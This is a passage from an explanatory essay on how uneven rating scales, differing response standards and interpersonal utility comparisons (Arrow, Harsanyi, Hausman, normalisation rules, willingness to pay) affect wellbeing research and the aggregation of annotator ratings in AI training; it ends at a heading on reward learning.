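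Suppose that in the example above people say they are "not too happy" below −1 and "very happy" above 1. Then 88% of A and 75% of B are at least "pretty happy", but 21% of A and 25% of B are "very happy". A reversal is possible because A has the larger share in the first comparison and B has the larger share in the second. But B gets the higher average only if the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is more than 3.4 times as large as the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy".

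Kaiser and Vendrik work through a real case, the Easterlin paradox, the finding that people in a country do not become happier on average as the country gets richer. In American surveys from 1973 to 2006, the share of "very happy" people fell as national income per person rose. The share of "not too happy" people also fell, but only about half as much. If the steps between answers are equal, average happiness declined slightly. It would have risen if the step from the bottom answer to the middle one were more than 2.11 times as large as the step from the middle to the top, which Kaiser and Vendrik think might be plausible. But even if the upper step were almost zero, the rise would not be statistically significant.

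Bond and Lang did find a significant rise in the same surveys. Their method lets happiness vary with national income among people who give the same answer, while Kaiser and Vendrik's assigns the same value to everyone who gives that answer. Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals that depend on this hidden variation speculative, since the answers contain no evidence of it. In German data, they found that reversals were impossible or implausible for almost all the standard demographic factors, whichever method they used.

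### Measuring how people use a scale

Whether a reversal is plausible depends on how people actually space the answers. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, measured this spacing and then tested how much published research depends on it. They summarise the unevenness of a scale with a number C:

C = standard deviation of the steps between adjacent answers / largest possible standard deviation of the steps

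C is 0 if all the steps are equal, and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur estimated C in four ways, using a sample of 1,268 British adults and scales from 0 to 10.

| Method | What participants did | C |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Half rated their life satisfaction as usual, and half read an instruction to treat every step as equal | 0.105 |
| Height | Rated how tall they were, and later gave their height in feet and inches | 0.111 |
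| Weight | Rated how heavy they were, and later gave their weight | 0.151 |
| Sliders | Moved sliders to show how far apart they took the answers to be | 0.105 |

Each method has a weakness. People may ignore the instruction, may rate their height differently from their happiness, and may not know how they use a scale. Results also differed on which steps were larger. But all four methods showed a fairly small departure from equal steps, and such different methods are unlikely to all underestimate it badly. Kaiser and Lepinteur consider a C of up to 0.15 plausible and anything above 0.3 unlikely.

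"Plausible" still allows the steps to be noticeably uneven. On a scale from 0 to 10, C is 0.15 if each of the five lower steps is worth 0.55 and each of the five upper steps 1.45. An improvement from 7 to 8 would then be worth 2.6 times as much as one from 2 to 3.

On a three-point scale, the same formula gives a C of 0.54 for reversing the ranking of groups A and B and 0.36 for reversing the Easterlin result. Both are above the 0.3 benchmark, so these reversals look unlikely. This conclusion is tentative because the benchmark comes from longer scales, and Kaiser and Vendrik think people may use three-point scales less evenly.

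Kaiser and Lepinteur also have evidence on the variation within each answer, which Bond and Lang and their critics disagree about. After people rated their life satisfaction with a whole number, the researchers asked them to place themselves more exactly within that answer. The finer scores produced almost the same estimates for unemployment, income, age and other factors as the whole numbers did. Variation within answers therefore seems to matter little on an 11-point scale, though there can be more of it when people choose from only three broad categories.

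### Which published results survive

The researchers then collected the data behind 72 papers on wellbeing and 14 on other subjects, such as trust, political preferences and attitudes to risk. They recalculated more than 30,000 estimates of how some factor relates to people's scores. For each estimate, they searched for the most even spacing of the answers that would overturn it.

If any increasing scale is allowed, some spacing reverses the direction of about 60% of the wellbeing estimates. With a C of at most 0.15, the share falls to 18%. Most of the estimates that reverse were already weak, and almost no estimate that was statistically significant at the 5% level changes direction. If people use the scale in roughly the same way, this is a strong reply to the claim that happiness research can't establish whether a factor goes with more or less happiness.

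Statistical significance is less secure. With a plausible spacing, 8% of the significant estimates lose their significance and 30% of the others become significant. Results that only just pass the 5% threshold are the most vulnerable, while about 95% of the estimates with a p-value below 0.001 stay significant at the 5% level on any increasing scale. A researcher could choose the spacing that gives the desired result, so it is safer to report how a result changes across several spacings.

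The relative sizes of effects are the least secure results. Economists often compare the effects of unemployment and income on life satisfaction to work out how much money would make up for losing a job. In studies that compare different people, unemployment has on average 2.37 times the effect of a one-unit rise in the logarithm of household income. If both effects are causal, it would take about 11 times the original income to offset unemployment. Depending on which plausible spacing is assumed between points on the satisfaction scale, the ratio can be anywhere from 1.32 to 3.29, or between 4 and 27 times the original income.

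Studies that follow the same people over time usually control better for differences in personality, but they give even less stable ratios. These range from 3.23 to 9.14, which means compensation of between 25 and more than 9,000 times the original income. The income effect in these studies is close to zero, so a small change in it greatly changes the ratio. No policymaker would pay compensation this large, but governments use wellbeing scores in cost-benefit calculations whose results depend on these ratios.

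An AI developer who combines ratings of several qualities into one objective has the same difficulty. If annotators rate answers for helpfulness and safety, uneven steps between points may still leave a careful answer with a higher safety score than a reckless one, but they can easily change how much helpfulness an AI system should give up for one more point of safety. Weighting the two scores equally would not solve this, because a point may be worth more at the bottom of the safety scale than in the middle of the helpfulness scale.

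### When groups have different standards

All of these tests assume that everyone uses the scale in the same way. Bond and Lang note that on a three-point scale, researchers can't tell whether men are happier than women or have lower standards for calling themselves happy. With a fourth answer, researchers can test whether two groups use the scale in the same way, if they assume happiness is normally distributed in each group. They use two of the boundaries between answers to line up the groups' scales, then check whether the third boundary falls in the same place. Bond and Lang rejected the hypothesis that the groups used the scale in the same way in every case they tested. But the test would also fail if happiness weren't normally distributed, so it can't show that standards are the only problem.

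Reports of illness in India are a clearer sign that people use different standards. The economist Amartya Sen observed in 2002, in a passage included in the lecture slides *Anchoring Vignettes* (2012), that Kerala had the longest life expectancy of any Indian state, about 74 years, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. States with poor medical care and short lives, such as Bihar, had the lowest rates. People who see doctors regularly are more likely to know that they are ill and to expect better health. A health service that relied on these reports would send money to Kerala instead of the states that need it more.

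King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, developed a way to measure and remove differences in the standards people use when they answer. Respondents rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They also used this scale to rate characters in short descriptions, called anchoring vignettes. Everyone reads about the same characters, so differences in their ratings should reflect their standards.

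In the simplest version of the method, the researcher replaces each person's own score with its position among the scores that person gave the characters. Suppose two people both rate their own influence 3 out of 5, and both also rate a villager whom officials ignore and a resident whose council acts on her complaints. The first person gives the villager 1 and the resident 4, so their own score falls between the two. The second gives the villager 3 and the resident 5, so they consider themselves no more influential than someone whom officials ignore. Their original scores were equal, but after the adjustment the first person, who has higher standards, ranks above the second.

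The correction can reverse a comparison between countries. *Anchoring Vignettes (II)*, a Harvard blog post about the method, reports that people in China rated their own political influence higher than people in Mexico did. After the correction, Mexico ranked higher, because the Chinese respondents had lower standards for what counts as having a say. Researchers can save money by giving the vignettes to only some participants and using their answers to estimate each group's standards.

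The method relies on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people apply the same standards to the characters as to themselves. Someone who is modest about their own influence but generous about a stranger's would violate this assumption. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands the characters' situations the same way. A reader in a city may imagine the ignored villager as an unlucky exception, while a reader in a remote district may imagine someone fairly typical. If either assumption fails more for one group than another, the correction introduces a new bias. The simple version also produces only an ordering, so it doesn't show how much more influence one person has than another.

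### Calibration questions

People may use the same scale differently. A person may give higher or lower scores overall, or use more or less of the scale's range, than other people do. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) estimates these differences using calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everyone who sees them.

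Suppose a researcher asks people to rate the darkness of three grey squares out of 10, and the average ratings are 2, 5 and 8. One person rates them 4, 7 and 10, which is two points above average each time. If they use the scale the same way for wellbeing, their 7 for life satisfaction corresponds to an average person's 5. Another person rates the squares 4, 5 and 6, so each point they move away from 5 corresponds to three points for an average person. If they also rate wellbeing this way, their 6 for life satisfaction corresponds to an average person's 8.

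Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in scale use among about 3,350 online workers, and these differences correlated with demographic characteristics. The correlation matters more than the size of the differences. Errors from scale use largely cancel out in large samples if high and low scorers are equally common in every group, but if one group tends to score higher because of how it uses the scale, collecting more answers makes the comparison more precise without removing the bias.

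These questions work only if people rate their lives the same way they rate other things. Benjamin and colleagues therefore try to separate general rating habits from those that apply to one aspect of wellbeing. The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), an evaluation by two wellbeing researchers, praises the method highly but describes the paper as an interim version that its authors plan to update.

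Shifting and stretching also can't describe every difference in how people use a scale. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some people use only a few prominent values, such as 0, 5 and 10. Moving or stretching the scale would leave their answers bunched together. Whether people answer this way depends mainly on education and, less strongly, on income. The habit has led researchers to underestimate how much income contributes to life satisfaction, and it may explain why education seems to contribute little or nothing once income is taken into account.

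Researchers who study shifting and stretching usually assume that each person's steps are equal, while Kaiser and Lepinteur assume that everyone uses the same steps. Nobody knows how much results would change if both assumptions were false. Kaiser and Lepinteur suggest combining the two approaches, which would require enough calibration questions to estimate both the length and the shape of each person's scale.

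### Why people might agree on what a scale means

Plant gives a reason to expect fewer differences than these findings suggest. He starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that conversation is cooperative. People who want to be understood use words as they expect their listeners to interpret them. A person who answers "How happy are you, from 0 to 10?" has to decide what the ends of the scale mean and how far apart the numbers are, without being able to discuss it.

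The economist Thomas Schelling found that when people have to coordinate without talking to each other, they often settle on whatever option stands out. Equal steps stand out on a numbered scale. Someone who privately used the numbers like the Richter scale, where each step is a tenfold increase, would have no reason to expect a researcher to guess this, so they would fail to communicate how they felt. If people also have a similar idea of how happy or unhappy a person can realistically be, they will tend to agree on the ends of the scale.

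Plant accepts that this shows only what it would be rational to do, not what people do. He therefore reviews the evidence and concludes that large departures from a common, linear scale are unlikely, and that plausible ones would change few practical conclusions. In the worst case he considers, women would be happier than men instead of less happy, and some countries would move slightly in the international rankings. He limits his claim to reports of feelings, which leaves open whether a gain in one person's welfare is as large as a gain in another's.

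The argument is most convincing for equal steps, since everyone sees the same numbers. It is weaker for the ends of the scale, because people learn what counts as a lot of influence, good health or a happy life from those around them. Two communities can each agree internally on what the ends mean and still differ from each other. The Chinese and Mexican answers look like an example of this, although they concern politics and not happiness. Kaiser and Lepinteur's estimates of C support Plant's view that people use the scale almost linearly, but their unemployment ratios show that almost equal steps aren't accurate enough for setting trade-offs.

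Individual scoring habits that cancel out in a national survey may matter in AI training, where far fewer people may judge each output. With five annotators, one person who never scores above 6 can change the average. An international dataset like PRISM can contain both these individual habits and differences between countries.

Pairwise comparisons avoid much of the problem. If an annotator always gives a higher score to the answer they prefer, their scores will rank two answers the same way however they shift, stretch or bend the scale. A developer could therefore convert ratings into comparisons between answers that the same person rated. But this discards any real information about how strongly annotators prefer one answer to another, and it works only if they are all judging the same quality.

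### When "helpful" means different things

Psychologists call a measure invariant if it works the same way across groups of people. Measurement non-invariance occurs when groups respond differently to a question because they understand it differently. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is a danger for RLHF because developers often ask annotators to judge abstract qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Annotators can read "helpful" as informative, supportive or practical enough to act on.

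Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a frightening diagnosis. Answer X gives detailed facts in a cold tone, and answer Y is kind but vague. All the annotators agree on how informative and how supportive each answer is:

| | Informative | Supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 9 | 3 |
| Answer Y | 4 | 8 |

Annotators who read "helpful" as "informative" give X a 9 and Y a 4. Those who read it as "supportive" give X a 3 and Y an 8. If half of the annotators read it each way, both answers average 6. If 70% read it as "informative", X averages 7.2 and Y averages 5.2. The reward model would then favour X's detailed facts because more annotators read "helpful" as "informative", even though the annotators don't disagree about anything they were asked to judge.

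Repeating the question won't reveal the problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give X a 9 every time. They will pass the consistency checks used to identify careless annotators and appear highly reliable. Their answers may reflect a genuine preference, but about a different quality from the one the developer meant to measure. Vignettes and grey squares won't help much either, because they correct for differences in how people score the same quality, and these annotators are scoring different qualities.

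Ghafouri and colleagues recommend methods that look for patterns across groups. One is to match annotators from different groups who otherwise give similar ratings, then find the items the groups still rate differently. Another is factor analysis, which could show whether high ratings for helpfulness go with high ratings for warmth in one group and for accuracy in another. Researchers can also interview annotators about how they understood the instructions.

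Interviews are likely to be necessary, because the patterns have more than one explanation. Two annotators may both understand "helpful" to include information and support, but disagree about which matters more to a frightened patient. Their ratings could look exactly like those of people who had read the word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues are right that developers shouldn't assume every disagreement is a difference in values, but developers also shouldn't assume a clearer definition would remove every disagreement. A developer who replaces "helpful" with separate questions about information, support and practicality will get answers that are easier to interpret, but will still have to decide how much each quality should count.

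## Weighing one person's gain against another's

Suppose a developer has solved every measurement problem described so far. Two people, P and Q, have settled preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and their choices between lotteries give each of them an exact cardinal utility for three options, X, Y and Z:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Q | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
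| Total | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

X has the highest total. But each person's scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, so the developer could just as well have recorded Q's utilities as 0.2, 2 and 0. Those numbers describe the same preferences, but the totals become 1.2, 2.0 and 0.9, so Y now has the highest total.

The arbitrary zeros don't affect which option has the highest total. If the developer added 10 to all of Q's utilities, every total would rise by 10 and X's would still be the highest. The result does depend on the exchange rate between P's units and Q's. Choosing X over Y gives P 1 more unit and leaves Q with 0.9 fewer, so X is better if one of Q's units is worth less than about 1.11 of P's, and Y is better if it is worth more. Z can't be best at any exchange rate because both people prefer X to it. Recording more of their choices wouldn't reveal the exchange rate, since each person's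 choices only weigh that person's own outcomes against each other.

### Robbins's objection

The economist William Stanley Jevons wrote in the nineteenth century that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, and that nobody could ever discover the difference if it applied equally to everything the person felt. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) traces the orthodox view in economics to a similar argument that Lionel Robbins made in 1932. Robbins held that nobody can learn by introspection what is going on in another person's mind, so "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people".

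Robbins knew that people make such comparisons all the time, but he thought they were value judgments. In 1938 he wrote that his own were "more like judgments of value" than judgments of fact (quoted in Hammond, 2012, *Interpersonal comparisons of utility*). On this view, an economist who claims that taxing the rich to help the poor will raise total utility is taking an ethical position that evidence about the tax can't establish.

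### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

If comparisons between people are value judgments, it is tempting to do without them and use only each person's ranking. Majority voting works this way, but it can fail to produce a ranking for the group. Suppose three voters rank three options as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

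Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's own preferences are transitive. If, among three voters, 1 and 3 prefer A to B, 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and 2 and 3 prefer C to A, then each option loses to another by two votes to one. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. A system that followed the majority could replace A with C, C with B and B with A, and end up where it started, with a majority in favour of every step.

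Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered methods that turn any group's individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive ranking for the group, and set four conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Pareto:** if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
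- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B, and not on what anyone thinks of C.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single person's preferences always become the group's preferences, whatever everyone else wants.

No method satisfies all four conditions. Majority voting respects unanimous preferences, compares two options at a time and has no dictator, but it does not produce a transitive ranking when majority preferences form a cycle.

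Weakening universal domain helps in special cases. Suppose the options lie on a line, such as levels of caution for a chatbot, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of such voters, majority voting never produces a cycle. But chatbot answers usually differ in several ways at once, and people who agree on how to order them by caution may disagree on how to order them by tone.

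Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a general method based on rankings must weaken independence to avoid dictators, small ruling groups and individual vetoes. Many methods do this, but they can produce different results from the same rankings. In one of the paper's examples, 23 voters rank three options, and the majority preferences form a cycle. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, ranks A first. Ranked pairs, which ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, ranks B first. The Borda rule, which gives points for each position in a ranking, ranks C first. A developer who picks one of these methods is therefore making a choice that the voters' rankings don't determine.

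### Why cardinal utilities are not enough

Unlike rankings, cardinal utilities measure how much people care. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that giving the method cardinal utilities doesn't solve the problem if they aren't comparable between people.

In the example, P's utilities for X and Y are 1 and 0. If independence holds, these are the only facts about P that can affect how the group ranks X against Y. But P's zero and unit are arbitrary, so 100 and 99, or 0.001 and 0, would carry the same information, which is only that P prefers X to Y. To express how strongly P prefers X, the developer would have to compare the step from Y to X with another step, such as the one from Y to Z, and independence rules that out. Only the order of the two options is left, so Arrow's theorem applies as before.

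A method can still avoid this result by comparing people's utilities directly or by letting other options influence the ranking of X and Y. Normalisation rules do the latter, because they rescale each person's utilities based on the other options so that the utilities can be added.

### What each kind of comparison permits

A comparison between people can be about how much they gain or about how well off they are. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) imagines having a concert ticket that he can't use and wondering which friend would enjoy the concert most. This is a comparison of differences, because it concerns how much each friend's utility would rise. Asking which friend is the least happy to begin with would be a comparison of levels. Different objectives need different comparisons:

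| Comparison available | Example | What a group objective can do |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | P is worse off with Y than Q is with X | Favour the option whose worst-off person does best |
| Differences | P gains more from X instead of Y than Q loses | Add utilities |
| Levels and differences | Both of the above | Add utilities, favour the worst-off, or give some weight to each aim |
| Position relative to a shared zero | P's experience of Y is neither good nor bad | Count the people for whom an option is good |

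List shows that any one of these comparisons is enough for some method to satisfy all of Arrow's conditions. Some of those methods are unattractive. For example, counting the people for whom an option is good ignores how good it is for them and needs a further rule for ties.

Adding utilities and favouring the worst-off are sensitive to different kinds of error. If the numbers for P and Q are comparable as they stand, X is the best option for the worst-off person, who gets 0.1 with X and 0 with either alternative. Now suppose P is much better off than assumed, and P's utilities should be 11, 10 and 10.9. X still has the highest total. But Q is now worse off than P under every option, so favouring the worst-off person means choosing Y.

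Harsanyi points out that anyone who accepts cardinal utilities and comparisons of levels between people must also accept comparisons of differences. Suppose P in situation A is exactly as well off as Q in situation B, and P in a better situation C is exactly as well off as Q in situation D. Then P gains as much by moving from A to C as Q gains by moving from B to D, which fixes the exchange rate between their units of utility.

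Some objectives require a meaningful zero as well as comparable levels and differences. For example, a developer might add the square roots of people's utilities so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. Raising a utility from 0 to 1 then adds 1 to the total, while raising one from 100 to 101 adds about 0.05. If the zero is arbitrary, someone could add 100 to everyone's utility, which would make the extra weight for the worse-off person almost disappear.

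Some theories of justice compare people without measuring their utility. John Rawls's theory gives priority to the worst-off, whom he came to define as those with the least of what he called primary goods, such as income and opportunities. List notes that comparing people's incomes is straightforward in principle, but income may not be what matters morally. Someone who needs expensive medical care can have a higher income than a healthy neighbour and still be worse off.

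### Imagining someone else's position

Harsanyi thinks that people can compare utilities by imagining themselves in each other's positions. The judge has to take on the other person's psychology as well as their circumstances. To decide how much a concert would be worth to a friend who loves Mozart, Harsanyi would have to imagine hearing it with the friend's musical education and temperament, even if he finds Mozart dull. He writes this as

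Uᵢ(A) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

Here Aᵢ is what person i has in situation A, and Rᵢ describes the personal characteristics that explain how i's utilities differ from other people's. The function V represents the psychological laws that determine utility from Aᵢ and Rᵢ. Because Rᵢ contains all the differences between people, V is the same for everyone, so its values are comparable between people.

Nobody knows what V looks like, and Harsanyi expects judges to make serious mistakes, especially about people from very different cultures. But he argues that a mistaken judgment can still be meaningful. He concedes that some cases may be impossible to decide, such as whether admirers of an obscure form of abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim, but he thinks few moral or political decisions depend on such cases.

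The weak point is the assumption that one function fits everyone. Jevons's doubt was that two people with the same circumstances, upbringing and behaviour might differ a thousandfold in what they feel. List argues that no observation could rule this out. Even if researchers knew every choice two people would make and recorded their facial expressions, heartbeats and brain activity, the evidence would fit both equal sensitivity and a thousandfold difference.

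List nevertheless denies that comparison is impossible. He compares the problem to a puzzle about translation from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A linguist hears people say "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit", but with suitable changes elsewhere in the dictionary, "undetached rabbit part" would fit the evidence equally well. People still translate, because they settle the matter by convention. They could settle comparisons of utility similarly, by assuming a fixed connection between utility and something observable. Survey researchers already make such an assumption when they treat one person's 7 out of 10 for life satisfaction as equal to another's. List also suggests giving certain states moral significance, for example by counting two people as equally badly off when both lack food and shelter.

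The economist Yew-Kwang Ng's proposal in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* can be seen as a connection of this type. Ng builds on Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment, the smallest change in happiness that a person can notice. If every such increment counts equally, no matter whose it is, it can serve as the missing unit. A benefit that raises P's happiness by ten increments is then worth twice as much as one that raises Q's by five. But a person who notices finer changes will have more increments between misery and bliss, and counting them can't show whether that person really has more at stake or is just better at telling similar feelings apart.

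Many decisions don't need an exact exchange rate between one person's units and another's. Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans, and we can answer that without one. In the example of P and Q, it would be enough to know that one of Q's units is worth between half and one of P's, since X is the best option throughout this range. If the range ran from half to double, the choice between X and Y would remain open, but we could still rule out Z.

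Robbins could accept all of this and reply that the value judgments enter through the assumptions. That seems right, but it doesn't make the judgments arbitrary. Someone who says how large a gain to Q would justify a given loss to P has stated an exchange rate, and other people can criticise it or test whether it gives acceptable results in other cases.

### Hausman's dilemma for preference satisfaction

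Daniel Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, reached a sceptical conclusion without relying on the claim that we can't directly observe other people's minds. He examined the theory that a person's welfare depends only on how well their preferences are satisfied. A preference is satisfied when the world is the way the person wants it to be, whether or not they feel satisfied. Comparing two people's welfare therefore requires comparing how far the world matches what each of them prefers.

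Rankings alone provide almost no basis for comparing one person's gain with another's. Someone can be at the top of their ranking, at the bottom or somewhere in between, but there is no fact about whether one person's in-between position is higher than another's. Counting the options below each position doesn't help, because any division of the world into options is arbitrary. Once the options include lotteries, infinitely many lie above and below every in-between position.

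Hausman argues that if cardinal utility has an upper and a lower limit, there is exactly one correct way to compare preference satisfaction between people, which he calls the zero-one rule. It assigns 1 to each person's best conceivable outcome and 0 to their worst. Two people at their worst outcomes have equal preference satisfaction, because neither has any preference satisfied. Anyone who still thinks one of them is worse off must have something else in mind, such as suffering.

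Hausman doesn't recommend the rule, because it implies that people who are good at imagining bliss are worse off, since their actual lives fall further short of the best they can conceive. He concludes that welfare isn't preference satisfaction, because morality requires comparisons between people and preference satisfaction supports only this implausible way of making them. He also rejects the proposal to compare people by imagining trading positions with them. Psychology may explain how an upbringing produces certain preferences, but he sees no evidence for converting those preferences into an impersonal amount of satisfaction.

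In a 1996 critical note on Hausman's article, Ruth Weintraub argues that his case for the zero-one rule fails. She also argues that requiring a theory of welfare to supply ethically acceptable comparisons would undermine other plausible theories of what is good for people.

Even if Hausman is wrong about welfare in general, his argument applies to a developer who has only preference data. Such data can support a rule that treats everyone's range as equal. To conclude that one person has more at stake than another, the developer needs other information, such as how much pain or illness each outcome would cause.

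### Harsanyi's theorem

Much earlier, Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, had given a famous argument for adding utilities. His theorem starts from three conditions. Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility. The preferences that guide decisions for the group satisfy them too. And if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is also indifferent. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. For two people,

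W = a × u(P) + b × u(Q)

apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

Two coin tosses show why the conditions lead to a sum. In one, heads gives P a utility of 1 and Q a utility of 0, and tails does the opposite. In the other, heads gives both people 1 and tails gives both 0. Each person has an expected utility of 0.5 either way, so both are indifferent and the group must be too. Writing W(1, 0) for the group's utility when P has 1 and Q has 0, this means

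½ W(1, 0) + ½ W(0, 1) = ½ W(1, 1) + ½ W(0, 0)

If W(0, 0) is 0, then W(1, 1) = W(1, 0) + W(0, 1), so the group must value a gain for both people at the sum of the values it places on each gain alone. Similarly, P is indifferent between a certain 0.3 and a 30% chance of 1 with 0 otherwise. If Q has 0 in every case, the group must value the certain 0.3 at 0.3 times the value of the full gain. The weights a and b are therefore W(1, 0) and W(0, 1), the values the group places on one unit for P and one unit for Q.

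Harsanyi's conditions don't determine those values. Requiring the group to respect a preference that everyone shares rules out negative weights for everyone, but leaves the ratio between positive weights open. X beats Y when a is more than 0.9 times b, and Y beats X when it is less, so the conditions allow either choice. Requiring equal weights doesn't settle the question, because doubling the numbers on Q's scale while halving b leaves every group decision unchanged. Equal weights mean something only after someone has chosen comparable units. According to Harsanyi, whether the weights have an objective basis or express a value judgment depends on how much factual information about the individuals is available.

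The theorem also has critics who reject its conditions. The two coin tosses are equally good for each person, but one always leaves the two people equal and the other never does. Someone who cares about equality might prefer the first, which Harsanyi's conditions rule out. In 1967 Peter Diamond raised a related objection about procedures. If a hospital considers it equally good to give its only kidney to either of two patients, the independence axiom implies that deciding by coin toss is no better than choosing one of them directly. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. A defender can reply that fair treatment matters to the patients and so belongs in their utilities, but then the developer has to measure how people value the procedure as well as the result.

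Another objection, which Harsanyi attributes to Arrow and Rawls, is that lottery-based utilities have no place in ethics because they express attitudes to gambling. P's lottery choices may give Z a utility of 0.9 because P loves Z almost as much as X, or because P likes Z only moderately but hates to risk losing it for a chance of X. In the second case, adding the 0.9 to Q's utility mixes how much P would benefit from Z with how P feels about risk.

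### Three ways to set the unit

Normalisation fixes the exchange rate by formula. Three common rules make each person's utilities span the same range, add up to the same total or have the same variance. Starting from the same preferences, they don't all choose the same option:

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's worst option is 0 and best is 1 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | X |
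| Each person's worst option is 0 and utilities sum to 1 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.47 | Y |
| Each person's utilities have mean 0 and variance 1 | 0.22 | 0.00 | −0.22 | X |

The utilities of P and Q already run from 0 to 1, so the range rule doesn't change them. To make each person's utilities sum to 1, the developer divides P's by 1.9 and Q's by 1.1. Each of Q's original units then counts about 1.73 times as much as one of P's. This is well above the 1.11 at which Y overtakes X, so Y wins. Each person's original utilities have a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the variance rule weights their units equally, and X wins again.

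The main argument for the range rule is that it treats people equally, in the sense that getting one's best option instead of one's worst counts the same for everybody. Nobody can gain influence by claiming to care a thousand times more than others. Hausman's reasoning about preference satisfaction, if accepted, also supports the rule, although his scale runs between the best and worst outcomes a person can conceive, not the best and worst on a short list. The rule's weakness is that each person's scale depends entirely on two options, so someone who finds one option dreadful and all the others nearly equal has little influence over the choice among the others.

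Making utilities sum to 1 is like giving each person a budget of points to divide among the options. Someone who likes many options must spread the points across them, while someone who cares about only one can put every point on it. One defense is that this protects people with few acceptable alternatives. Q likes only Y, whereas P would be almost as happy with Z as with X. But Z isn't going to win, so liking it doesn't help P, who still gets the worst possible result when Y is chosen. The rule also requires choosing a zero point for each person's utilities. If the developer added 1 to all of P's utilities before dividing by their sum, P's shares would become much more equal, and P would have even less influence.

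Researchers who study how much welfare a voting rule can lose often assume that each voter's utilities sum to 1. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) requires only that every utility lie between 0 and 1. One voter's utilities can therefore range from 0 to 1 and another's from 0.4 to 0.5, so adding them assumes that the units are already comparable. Both are modelling assumptions, and a guarantee about total welfare that depends on either one also depends on a comparison between people.

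The variance rule takes account of every option, so unlike the range rule, it doesn't let a single extreme option set a person's whole scale. It is meant to give each person an equal say in the outcome. When people's utilities are uncorrelated, the variance of the totals is the sum of the individual variances, so equal variances mean that everyone contributes equally to the differences between the options. But the rule depends on which options are listed and how many there are, so whoever writes the list can alter people's influence.

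Adding an exact copy of Z shows the problem. The range rule's weights don't change. Under the sum rule, P's utilities now add up to 2.8 instead of 1.9, so the weight of each of P's original units drops from 0.53 to 0.36, while Q's weight stays the same. The variance rule's weights also change, but by less. Such duplication could easily happen with a chatbot, which can produce many almost identical answers to the same prompt.

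If Z is removed, leaving only X and Y, P's best is X and Q's best is Y. All three rules then give P and Q equal and opposite scores, so X and Y tie. Nobody prefers Z to X, yet including Z decides whether X or Y wins. This can happen because the rules escape Arrow's theorem by giving up independence. Hausman's wider scale would prevent the result from changing with the list, but a researcher would then have to find out the best and worst outcomes that each person can imagine.

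None of the three rules can account for one person having more at stake than another. Suppose two friends are choosing between two restaurants. One slightly prefers the Thai restaurant, and the other has a peanut allergy and could end up in hospital after eating there. With only two options, all three rules rescale the mild preference and the danger to the same size, so the result is a tie. On a scale that included everything the friends could conceive, the mild preference would cover a tiny part of the range, which is a strong reason to prefer such a scale where one can be measured. With a short list of options, normalisation is easier to defend when there is no reason to think the stakes differ much between people.

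### Money as a common unit

Adding up people's willingness to pay in dollars also sets an exchange rate between their utilities, even though the amounts are already in the same unit. That rate favours those for whom a dollar matters less.

Suppose P earns $20,000 a year and Q earns $200,000, and the utility each of them gets from income is its natural logarithm. On this assumption, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to P as to Q. If a benefit raises a person's utility by b, the most they would pay for it is

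willingness to pay = income × (1 − exp(−b))

P would pay about $199 for a benefit of 0.01, and Q would pay about $1,990. The benefit is the same size for both, but Q's counts ten times as much when the dollar amounts are added.

Suppose a policy lowers P's utility by 0.01 and raises Q's by 0.005. P would pay $199 to stop it, and Q would pay $998 to have it. In a cost-benefit analysis that adds up dollars, the policy shows a net gain of about $800, although total utility falls. A company would make the same kind of error if it tuned an AI assistant to whatever its users would pay most for, because wealthier users' preferences would count for more, as Q's do here.

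Economists usually defend the calculation on the grounds that the winners could compensate the losers. If Q paid P $500, both would be better off than without the policy, and no comparison between them would be necessary. This argument is good if Q actually pays, but if the compensation is only hypothetical, P bears a real loss and the calculation counts money that P never receives. Another defence is that governments can choose the policies with the largest dollar gains and deal with inequality through taxes, but this works only if the taxes make up for P's losses.

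An analyst can instead give P's dollars more weight. With a weight of ten, P's loss counts as $1,990 against Q's $998, and the policy fails. The weight of ten comes from assuming that P and Q both have logarithmic utility in the same units. If the value of an extra dollar fell with the square of income, the weight would be 100.

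## How reward learning combines people's comparisons

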